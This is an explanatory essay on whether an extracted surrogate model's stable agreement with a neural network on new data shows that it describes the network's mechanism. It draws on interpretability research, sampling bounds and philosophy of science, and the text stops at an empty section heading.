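# Is predictive stability under new data enough to trust an extracted model of an AI?

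## Extracted models and what it means for one to keep predicting

A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic on unlabeled numbers. Someone can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore often extract a simpler model, usually called a surrogate, that is small enough for a person to follow, and offer it as a description of what the network does. The network being described is called the target network.

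Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor has to find out how it decides. She has a surrogate, a decision tree whose nine branches test an applicant's income, debts and years in work. For six months she runs every new application through both models, and they agree every time. The tree doesn't test the applicant's postcode. Can she conclude that the network doesn't use postcodes either?

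Six months of agreement give her good reason to expect agreement next week, provided next week's applicants resemble the earlier ones. A finding about postcodes is a different claim, and the agreement may not support it. In this bank's region, postcode may track income so closely that a network relying on one and a tree relying on the other would have agreed throughout. Audits often depend on claims of this kind. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, describe audits as checks for a hidden mechanism behind benign behavior, which they class as a claim about how a system computes rather than what it outputs.

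### Four kinds of surrogate

Researchers have extracted models like the auditor's tree since at least the 1990s. A decision tree is a chain of questions about the input, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer gives the verdict. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the verdict. To build either, a researcher can run the network on many inputs, record its answers, and fit a tree or list that gives the same answers. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, works this way, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) names it among the early methods. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a later way to extract rule lists, points out that TREPAN treats the network as a black box, using only the labels the network produces.

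A circuit is a part of the network's own graph of units and connections, running from inputs to outputs, that researchers hold responsible for some behavior. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the aim as finding the smallest such part that explains what a language model does on a given task. In most studies, researchers choose the connections one at a time by interfering with each and watching the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a common score, circuit error, as the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different output from the whole network. Researchers look inside the network to build a circuit, but this score compares outputs, as the auditor does with her tree.

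A researcher can also begin with an algorithm. She writes down the steps she suspects the network follows, with a variable for each intermediate result, and then searches the network's activations (the values its units take on for a particular input) for places that carry those variables. Her surrogate consists of the algorithm and an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. For example, the map might set a variable to 1 when a certain neuron's activation exceeds 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. Méloux and colleagues call a map consistent if computing a step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then computing the step in the algorithm.

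The newest kind is the replacement model, a copy of a language model in which more readable parts replace some of the originals. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that researchers at the AI company Anthropic built using transcoders. A transcoder is a layer that learns to predict a network layer's output from that layer's input while keeping most of its own units at zero on any one input. The units that switch on often correspond to something a person can name, and researchers can trace how one leads to another.

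A tree or rule list of the TREPAN type needs only the network's outputs, so an outsider can build one for a closed network. Circuits, alignment maps and replacement models all require access to internal activations. That access gives their builders more data, but it doesn't by itself make the result a correct account of the internals.

### Fidelity and predictive stability

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target network's on a given set of inputs. Where the output is a decision, it can be a simple share: *NN2Rules* defines it as the fraction of test cases on which the rule list and the network decide alike. Where the output is a number, researchers can use the coefficient of determination, as Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, does. With f for the network and g for the surrogate,

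R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

A perfect match scores 1. A surrogate that always answered with the network's average output would score 0.

Published fidelity scores can be high. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports results for decision trees extracted from several small neural networks, using medians over 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Fidelity was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines false alarms and misses, and was 0.997 on a dermatology dataset of 366 samples and 0.842 on a prostate cancer dataset of 97 samples.

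Fidelity differs from accuracy because it measures agreement with the network, which may be wrong. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate is therefore a poor choice for forecasting costs, but an auditor wants to learn about the network, including its mistakes. For this reason, *NN2Rules* also measures fidelity on only the test cases that the network gets wrong. This check is informative because a tree that agreed with the network only where the network was right might have learned the task but little about the network.

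Predictive stability is fidelity that stays high on fresh inputs, meaning inputs that weren't used to build the surrogate. Its strength as evidence depends on where those inputs come from. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a range of standards. Under the weakest, the surrogate must match the original model on a finite set of points; under a stricter one, on every plausible input, for instance everything that resembles the real data; and under the strictest, on every input in the domain. The auditor's six months of applications fall under the weakest standard, and another six months would only add more points. Her tree could still differ from the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those she used to build and test it.

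An extracted model can sometimes match the original exactly. According to the same survey, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, into a single tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every input. The single tree follows one path to one leaf instead of combining predictions, so the two models reach their answers differently even though they always agree.

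### Three things a surrogate can match

A network's mechanism is the set of intermediate steps by which it turns an input into an output, and the causal relations among those steps. The causal relations matter because a network can contain a value that no later step uses. For example, an applicant's postcode might be clearly readable from the loan network's activations but have no effect on any decision. An experimenter can test for an effect with an intervention, in which she sets an internal value by hand, lets the rest of the computation run, and observes what changes.

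A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the target network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms to illustrate how two programs can produce the same output by different steps. One program sorts a list by swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order; another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Olah adds that two sorting programs forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. How much a match proves therefore depends on what has to match, and there are three candidates.

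Fidelity measures how well an extracted model matches the original's **outputs on observed inputs**. For surrogates such as trees and rule sets, it is by far the most common check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations of AI. Of these, 34 compare a surrogate's outputs with the network's, and three compare how the two models justify their outputs. Those three compare, for example, which input features matter most to each model, but they don't examine hidden steps either. The review includes such checks because a surrogate can perform about as well as the original without relying on the same reasoning.

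**Outputs after an internal change.** In this test, the experimenter changes a value inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the surrogate, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. She needs to know which part of the surrogate corresponds to which part of the network. A circuit inherits that correspondence from the network and an alignment map gives it explicitly, but a tree fitted to labels has no obvious counterpart to a hidden neuron. Ameisen and colleagues rely on tests of this kind. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make their replacement model's outputs exactly equal the original's, but they warn that this does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations, while Olah uses it to mean that the models follow the same steps. A surrogate could pass a short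 list of perturbation tests and still follow different steps, so passing them is best treated as evidence of faithfulness in Olah's sense, not proof.

Changing the input is a milder test that needs no access to internals. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) delete sentences from a prompt and compare how far the answers of two language models shift. Their setting differs from the auditor's because their surrogates are independently trained open models standing in for closed ones, but the same test would work on her tree. The deletion test shows which parts of the input affect the output. Chlenski and colleagues note that it does not reveal a complete internal mechanism.

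The most demanding kind of match requires the surrogate to compute the same intermediate results as the network, with the same causal relations among them. A surrogate that met this standard would also match the network's outputs, both on ordinary inputs and after an internal change, but a surrogate that matches those outputs may not share the intermediate results. This match is also harder to test. An experimenter can compare two outputs directly, but to compare intermediate results she must first decide what counts as one and where in the network to look for it.

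### Two ways to compute XOR

A very small example shows how far apart outputs and steps can be. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is on and then exclude the case where both are:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Another is to list the two cases that should give a 1 and check whether either holds:

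(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

Call them the exclusion version and the two-case version. The table gives every intermediate value of each.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Output, exclusion version | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | Output, two-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
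| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two output columns agree in all four rows, which cover every possible input. If a network computed XOR by exclusion and the surrogate used the two-case version, fidelity would always be 100%, and no new data could distinguish them. This problem is harder than the auditor's possible confusion of postcode with income, which one well-chosen applicant, such as a high earner in a poor district, might reveal.

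The two versions keep different information in their intermediate values. When exactly one input is on, the exclusion version has the values 1 and 0 whichever input it is, so the information about which one was on is gone by the last step. The two-case version still has that information at the same point, but its values are 0 and 0 both when neither input is on and when both are, two cases that the exclusion version keeps apart. The versions therefore differ in more than labels, since no recoding of one pair of values can recover the other.

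The difference would also matter to anyone who wanted to modify the network. Holding "a AND b" at 0 turns the exclusion version into plain OR, which returns 1 when both inputs are on, but holding any one intermediate value fixed in the two-case version never produces OR. An engineer planning an edit from the wrong diagram would look for a part that isn't there. Interchange interventions, which carry an internal value from one input to another, can also distinguish the versions.

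These two candidates are not the only ones. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 distinct formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep. XOR is a convenient case, though, because its domain is so small that all the formulas must agree on every input. A loan network has vastly more possible inputs, which creates more chances for a wrong surrogate to make a wrong prediction, but also more room for different mechanisms to produce the same decisions.

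### Four answers to the auditor

Researchers who would trust the tree argue that matching the network on fresh inputs is the test that matters, and that further tests add little. Others reply that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so the auditor may use her tree to forecast the network's decisions but not to describe how the network reaches them. Advocates of causal abstraction would have her intervene on the network's internal states and on the corresponding parts of the surrogate, and accept the surrogate only if the effects match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that she should first state exactly which questions about the network her surrogate has to answer, and then trust it only for claims that she has tested against rival explanations.

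## The case that stable prediction is enough

After six months the auditor can predict what the loan network will do with almost any applicant, and she has checked this on applications she didn't use to build her tree. A defender of the tree would say that this is what explanations are for, and that she can stop there. A short argument from probability theory can turn a record of agreement into a guarantee, and philosophers of science defended similar views long before neural networks.

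### A guarantee from sampling

Suppose the auditor finishes the tree, stops changing it, and then compares it with the network on n new applications, which arrive independently of one another from a single population. Let ε be the disagreement rate, the share of that population on which the two models would decide differently. She can't observe ε. But if the models agree on all n applications, two lines of algebra limit how large it can plausibly be:

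P(no disagreement in n applications) = (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

e^(−εn) < δ whenever ε > ln(1/δ)/n

The first line holds because each application has a 1 − ε chance of agreement, the chances multiply, and 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε). The second line shows that a tree whose disagreement rate exceeds ln(1/δ)/n has a chance below δ of passing the test without a mismatch. So if a tree passes without a mismatch, its disagreement rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ.

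For n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this shortcut, 3 divided by the sample size, the rule of three. She can raise her confidence to 99.9% with the same 3,000 applications if she accepts a bound of 0.23%, but making the bound ten times tighter at the same confidence takes ten times as many applications. The record doesn't have to be perfect. With three disagreements among the 3,000, a similar calculation gives a 95% confidence bound of about 0.26%.

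The confidence level describes the test, not the particular tree. It means that any tree with a disagreement rate above 0.1% would fail at least 95% of the time. If the auditor tested only bad trees, any that passed would still be bad.

Even so, the formula contains no term for the network's size, its number of layers or how she built the tree, so it applies equally to a network with ten neurons and one with a billion. She needs to see only the network's decisions, not its internal values, so the bank could keep the network on its own servers.

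### Predicting data and fitting them

The guarantee depends on applications to fresh data. There is an old dispute about whether facts support a theory more if the theory predicted them than if its author built it to fit them. In the 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Huygens, Popper and Kuhn among those who thought so, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who did not.

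The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Maher's best-known example. A man watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. A woman writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and her first 99 are correct. Although the same 99 results are confirmed for both, most people would trust her prediction for the hundredth flip much more than his. Maher argues that this is because her success, unlike his recital, is evidence of a reliable method. A guesser would get 99 flips right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so even someone who had put the chance of a reliable method at one in a trillion would have to conclude that she had one.

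A surrogate is in the man's position on the data that researchers used to build it, and in the woman's position on all other data, including data that already existed. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if a theory's author did not build the theory to fit it, even if the evidence was already known. If the auditor had set aside a fifth of last year's applications before fitting her tree, they would have been as good a test as next month's applications, provided the two sets of applicants were alike.

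Measurements contain noise, and a model with many adjustable parts can fit the noise along with the pattern, in which case it will predict badly. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) gave this as a reason for preferring prediction, and it does not rely on timing. The auditor's defender can therefore accept most of what Mill and Keynes said against prediction. Mill thought that successful predictions impress only the ignorant. Keynes objected more carefully that the order of events adds nothing. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, he argued, usually has some independent reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason.

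Their remedy uses a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so each extra parameter counts against a model. When scientists can compute this score for two theories, Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters who predicted the data and who accommodated them. When they can't, success on data that weren't used to build a theory is evidence that it isn't overfitted. A network's decisions aren't noisy the way measurements are, but a tree with enough branches can still fit accidents of the particular applicants it was built on.

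The woman's 99 correct calls are good evidence that she has some reliable method, but they don't show whether she rigged the coin, bribed the person flipping it, or worked out the physics. Similarly, the tree's agreement with the network on fresh applications is good evidence that it reliably predicts the network's decisions, but a defender needs a further argument to claim that it also describes the steps the network takes to reach them.

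Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true, and later versions of the argument rest on predictive success in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics cite false theories and assumptions that led to good predictions, such as Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy and some of the assumptions that Adams and Leverrier used to locate Neptune. Some realists reply that the parts of those theories that produced the successes usually survived into later science. Leconte (2017) accepts only that some part of a successful theory is true, without our knowing which part. That would be little help to an auditor who wants to know whether an extracted model is right about one particular feature.

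### Asking only for what can be observed

Bas van Fraassen answers the miracle argument by setting a lower standard for theories. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. On this view, someone can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things such as electrons.

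Empirical adequacy is a higher standard than a good test record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that it covers every actual observable phenomenon, past and future, including those nobody ever checks. It is still a weaker claim than truth, but van Fraassen thought that the success of science gives no reason to go further. Scientists drop theories that fail, so it is unsurprising that the remaining ones predict well, and a theory can survive this selection without being true. Surrogates are selected in a similar way. A researcher fits several trees, discards those that mispredict the network, and publishes the one that is left. This selection can explain the tree's good record without any hidden resemblance to the network.

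Van Fraassen also held that simplicity and explanatory power are practical virtues, which make a theory useful without making it more likely to be true. This applies to surrogates because people extract them mainly for readability. The encyclopedia entry cites an experiment by Lombrozo (2007) in which people chose between two explanations of a patient's symptoms, a single disease or a pair of diseases. A majority favored the pair only when they were told it was ten times as likely. A tree that fits on one page may likewise persuade people because it is simple.

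The auditor's defender can draw on constructive empiricism, a respectable position on which one can accept a theory while staying agnostic about its unobservable parts. By analogy, the auditor can use her tree every day while staying agnostic about whether anything in the network corresponds to its branches. But her finding about postcodes was a claim that there is such a correspondence, so she would have to give it up or support it in some other way.

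The analogy also fits some audits better than others. Van Fraassen counted as observable whatever people could perceive without instruments if they were in the right place, which includes the moons of Jupiter and excludes electrons. An engineer with access to a network can print its hidden activations as easily as its outputs, so for her the activations seem to be among the phenomena that an adequate account has to fit. Only an outsider who receives nothing but decisions is in a position much like the physicist's. Even a constructive empiricist has a reason to go beyond the existing records. Monton and van Fraassen (2003) argue that good scientists run experiments to produce phenomena that nobody has observed before, and changing an internal value in a network to see what happens is such an experiment.

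### What researchers want an explanation for

AI researchers have had a version of this argument. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, argues that transcoders that can write to several later layers at once can match a network's behavior while leaving out steps that the network takes. Its main example is a tiny network whose four inputs are each +1 or −1. When the work first appeared online, a reader, apparently the researcher Jacob Drori, commented that faithfulness was really about out-of-distribution generalization. The reader suggested a different test, which was to give the network and the replacement model inputs other than +1 and −1 and look for cases where their outputs differed.

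Georg Lange, a co-author, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, and thought the test might be worth running on real language models. But he did not equate faithfulness with matching behavior. He wrote that two models could both multiply arbitrary numbers perfectly, one by adding x to itself y times and the other by the method children learn in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but their internal circuits would differ. The reader declined to argue about definitions and said that unfaithfulness mattered to him only insofar as it led to wrong predictions about out-of-distribution behavior.

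This position is more demanding than the one the auditor's record supports. Six months of ordinary applications would not satisfy someone who wants correct predictions on unusual inputs, and the sampling bound doesn't cover those inputs. The position is also a considered one, since Drori's own *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that a method for pruning networks can find circuits that were not really in the original, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance.

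Lange's example shows that the two standards differ in principle, but how often they differ in practice depends on what counts as behavior. Repeated addition with y equal to 10²⁰ would take more than 3,000 years at a billion additions per second, so the two procedures agree everywhere only if running time doesn't count as behavior. They would also respond differently to damage or editing. A defender of the predictive view could fairly reply that a surrogate should have to predict these differences too. But a surrogate that has to predict the effects of internal edits needs parts that correspond to the network's, and requiring those parts concedes much of what the other side wanted.

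Testing on unusual inputs also has limits. In *How far can observation take us*, a study of a very small XOR network, outputs could not definitively distinguish the two leading candidate circuits, even on inputs such as (0, 10), far from the zeros and ones of the original task.

Work on language models gives the predictive standard stronger support. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that researchers usually can't check an explanation of a model's behavior against the true causes, because nobody knows them. They ask instead whether the explanation helps predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt. In one case a model made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which a researcher can test.

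The team built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviors and runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each. They then asked another AI model to estimate, from a transcript of the behavior, how likely a proposed edit was to change it. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that read the first model's internal activations. None of the tools made the predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but the transcript usually showed those already, and the tools' output almost never included the causal link between them.

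So looking inside the model gave no predictive advantage in a setting where it might well have helped. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviors were fairly simple, and that anyone able to run the model could have got the answers by trying the edit. The tools also only read activations, without changing them, so the result leaves open whether interventions would have helped. The researchers meet the predictive standard partly by definition, because the full version of *Would this change your answer?* (2026) defines an explanation as a claim about the model's behavior, not its internal computation.

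### When the guarantee applies

The sampling bound is a theorem, so one can only doubt whether a real audit meets its conditions. The auditor's six months of applications meet them poorly.

She was supposed to fix the tree before the test. In practice she would probably try several trees, or repair one after each mismatch and run it again on the same applications. Suppose she has M candidates and keeps one that agrees with the network on all n. The chance that some bad candidate slips through is at most M times the chance for a single one, or M × e^(−εn), and the bound becomes

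ln(M/δ)/n.

With a million candidates and the same 3,000 applications, the figure is 16.8/3,000, or about 0.56%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in a child-rearing study that the philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses. The study compared so many infant experiences, including weaning and toilet training, with later traits that some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance.

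A bound of 0.56% is still low after a million attempts. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which favors small surrogates. If each question comes from a list of 300, there are about 5 × 10²⁵ possible decision trees with nine leaves. An auditor who searched all of them on her test data and found a perfect match would still have a bound of about 2.1%. For a surrogate with millions of adjustable numbers, this calculation generally gives no useful limit. The auditor can avoid the increase that comes from searching many candidates by choosing her tree on one set of applications and testing it once on another.

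Independence is harder to arrange, because applications come in clusters from people with the same employer or adviser. If her 3,000 applications were 300 groups of ten near-copies, she would have learned about as much as from 300 independent ones, and the bound would be 1%.

The bound also requires that future applicants come from the same population. Suppose the tree and the network disagree only about self-employed applicants with foreign income, who make up one applicant in 2,000. The disagreement rate is then 0.05%, well within the bound. If the bank opens a branch near a border and these people become one applicant in 20, the rate rises to 5%, although neither model has changed. More generally, if no type of applicant becomes more than r times as common as before, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of r. An auditor therefore has a guarantee for the new population only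 if they can defend a value for r, and that guarantee is weaker than the original.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound limits only the average error rate. A rate of 0.1% allows up to about 1,000 errors in a million uses, and these could all fall on the residents of one small district. The tree would then be wrong about everyone who lives there, and those may be the only errors that matter in an audit of discrimination.

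Rare inputs may not appear in the test. An input type that occurs once in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000). The auditor would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who knew which applications she would test could also build a surrogate that matched the model on those and misled her elsewhere. For reasons like these, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) judged three published circuits on the inputs where each diverged most from the full model, in addition to any average score. Such a search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but if it finds none, there is no simple formula for how much that should reassure the auditor.

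### What a high score can leave out

The bound applies to models that give yes-or-no answers. When the output is a number and fidelity is measured by R², a high score can hide a different kind of gap. Eshbaugh studied this with what he calls the linearity score, the R² between a network's outputs and those of its best linear surrogate. A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces most of what the network does.

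He first checked the score on noisy artificial data from the curve y = x·sin(x). The network fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.98. A linear model could not fit the curve, and the linearity score was −0.01, as it should be.

On the medical insurance data, the linearity score was the 0.92 already mentioned, yet the surrogate predicted the true costs less well than either the network or an ordinary linear model. The network's advantage over a simple model came from the part of its function that the surrogate left out. An analyst who reported that the network was roughly a linear formula would have been right about most of its output but would have missed the reason for using a network. The surrogate did worse than even the ordinary linear model because it had learned from the network's predictions, including their consistent errors, rather than from the true costs.

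Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices. He trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on three income groups. He measured each model's root-mean-square error against the true prices.

| Income group | Fidelity to the network (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
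| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest group, fidelity fell by more than half, and no amount of new data from the middle of the distribution would have revealed this drop. In the highest group, fidelity held steady while the network became so much less accurate that the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Anyone who took steady fidelity to mean the network was still working well would have missed its loss of accuracy.

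Eshbaugh concludes that fidelity is informative about a network's behavior but not necessarily about the structure in the data that makes its predictions good. The auditor's concern is broader, because she wants to understand the network whether or not it predicts well. Eshbaugh's experiments are also small, with simple networks and only linear surrogates, and a defender of stable prediction can fairly answer that nobody should have been satisfied with a score of 0.92. A better surrogate would leave a smaller gap, but the auditor couldn't tell from the score alone what was in it. She would have to examine the cases where the two models disagree, which she can do only if her sample contains some.

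## The case that behavior does not settle the mechanism

Suppose the auditor keeps improving her tree until it matches the network's answer on every application anyone could submit. Critics of the predictive view say she still wouldn't know how the network decides. Many mechanisms could produce those answers, and her evidence fits all of them equally well.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A statistical model's parameters are unknown numbers estimated from data, and they are identifiable if different values always imply different probabilities for the data. For example, a machine might multiply its input by a and then multiply the result by b, while an observer sees only the input and the final output. If the output is always six times the input, the observer can identify the product ab as 6 but can't identify a and b themselves, which could be 2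 and 3 or 1 and 6.

More data won't solve this problem. With noisy measurements, ten readings might leave the observer unsure whether the product is 5.9 or 6.1. A million readings would settle that, but the observer would know no more about the factors than before. Similarly, more samples tighten the auditor's bound, but the bound covers only the network's outputs, not the steps that produce them.

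An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence, apart from differences that people have agreed to ignore. The evidence may include activations and interventions as well as outputs, so an explanation that can't be identified from outputs alone might still be identifiable with more access. Some differences are plainly trivial, such as the order in which a programmer lists the units of a layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, point out that artificial neural networks are almost always non-identifiable. One reason is that their units can be reordered. Another is that modern networks have far more parameters than they need, so many settings give the same behavior.

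### Pictures, statements and mimicry

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tried to explain large neural networks, because they could record what people did but not the mental steps that led to it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. In his terms, a surrogate that matches a network on every input is weakly equivalent to it, but is strongly equivalent only if it is also mechanistically faithful.

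In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as spatial arrays, much like pictures, or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior could not settle the matter because an experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

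He proved this for a general kind of theory with three parts. An encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, a transformation T turns one state into the next, and a decoding D turns a state into a response. Now take a rival theory with different internal states, and let f be a one-to-one translation from the original states into the rival's, with an inverse f⁻¹ that a computer could calculate. The rival can use

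E\*(S) = f(E(S)), T\* = f · T · f⁻¹, D\* = D · f⁻¹,

where the operation on the right is applied first. So T\* translates a state back into the original terms, applies the original transformation, and translates the result forward again. If T takes state I to state J, then T\* takes f(I) to f(J), and D\* turns f(J) into the response that D would have given for J. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. The proof has one condition, which Anderson calls the preservation of internal distinctions: if the rival's encoding merges two states that the original keeps apart, no translation can recover the difference.

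His example comes from experiments in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of ones and zeros and turns it a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of line segments, with their lengths and their angles to the letter's axis. A process that changes the stated angle by a few degrees per step would need just as many steps, so both theories can predict that people take longer to judge a more tilted letter.

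One objection Anderson considered is that T\* seems needlessly complicated, since it contains the original T. He answered that the proof shows only that some mimicking process exists, and that in real examples a simpler one had always been found. Another objection is that the translations take time, so T\* has to run faster to produce the same reaction times. Anderson conceded that better knowledge of the brain might rule this out. A third objection is related to the dispute about prediction and accommodation. If the picture theory predicted a result and someone then adjusted the propositional theory to fit that result, the picture theory seems to deserve the credit. Anderson agreed that a theory earns credit this way, but he gave it to the representation and the process jointly, because the same representation with other processes would have predicted something else.

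Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1979) that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and he criticized five fallacies in the argument. In the theorem's equations, the mimicking theory goes through the original's steps one by one in translated form. The theorem therefore shows that behavior leaves open the format of the internal states, but not that it leaves open the steps. Anderson came close to saying this himself when he endorsed the feeling some people have that the distinction between two theories becomes "almost meaningless" if their operations correspond so exactly.

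Anderson thought, however, that decisive physiological data could settle the question. Anyone who can read a network's activations has equivalent data, so his pessimism applies best to an outsider like the auditor.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a pair of systems that really do differ in their steps. He argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He rejects a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Under the version he rejects, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever a judge might type is intelligent.

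Block's counterexample is a machine for one-hour conversations. Someone can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party speaks sensibly. They might decide this by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. The machine stores these strings. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

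Block's machine responds sensibly to anything, yet he concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. If he is right, even a perfect match in behavior over all possible inputs leaves out something that matters, at least to someone who wants to know whether a system thinks.

The machine is possible only in principle. An hour of typing at 50 words a minute produces 3,000 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12,000 strings of that length, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are far too many to store. Anyone who knows a system's size can therefore rule out some mechanisms without looking inside. A network with a few thousand parameters that gives reasonable decisions on billions of different loan applications can't be storing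 each decision separately. But size doesn't rule out rivals that are about as compact as the real mechanism, which are the ones an auditor has to worry about.

Block didn't think every difference in processing mattered. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work on quite different engineering principles, and he said it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, disqualify a system from counting as intelligent. So whether a difference between two mechanisms matters depends on the question someone is asking about them.

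### Two networks that triple a number

Block's machine could never be built, but *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) gives a much smaller example that uses ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The example has two networks, each with one input x, two ReLU units and one output. Both have input weights 1 and 2. Network A has output weights 1 and 1, and network B has output weights 1.5 and 0.75.

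A: 1 · max(0, x) + 1 · max(0, 2x) = 3 · max(0, x)

B: 1.5 · max(0, x) + 0.75 · max(0, 2x) = 3 · max(0, x)

The two outputs agree for every number x, a stronger match than any test could establish. Here is what happens internally when x = 2.

| | Unit 1's activation | Unit 2's activation | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Output | Output with unit 2 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
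| Network B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Unit 2 supplies two thirds of the output in network A and half of it in network B. The activations are the same in both networks on every input, so an analyst who recorded them but ignored the output weights would find no difference. Switching off unit 2 reveals it.

Reordering the units of a ReLU network and rescaling a unit usually count as trivial changes. Rescaling multiplies a unit's input weight by a positive number and divides its output weight by the same number, which leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. These changes cannot turn A into B, because rescaling preserves the product of a unit's input and output weights, and reordering only changes the order of those products. The products are 1 and 2 in A, and 1.5 and 1.5 in B.

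Armenta also tries a much richer record of behavior than the output alone, a table called the knowledge matrix. It lists how much each part of the input contributes to each output, plus a total for the network's constant terms. He proves that for ReLU networks, this matrix depends only on how the function behaves close to the input, except at points where a unit is just switching on or off. A and B have the same matrix at every x. The input gradients that many popular explanation methods use also depend only on the function, so they can't distinguish A from B either.

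### Equal functions with different hidden layers

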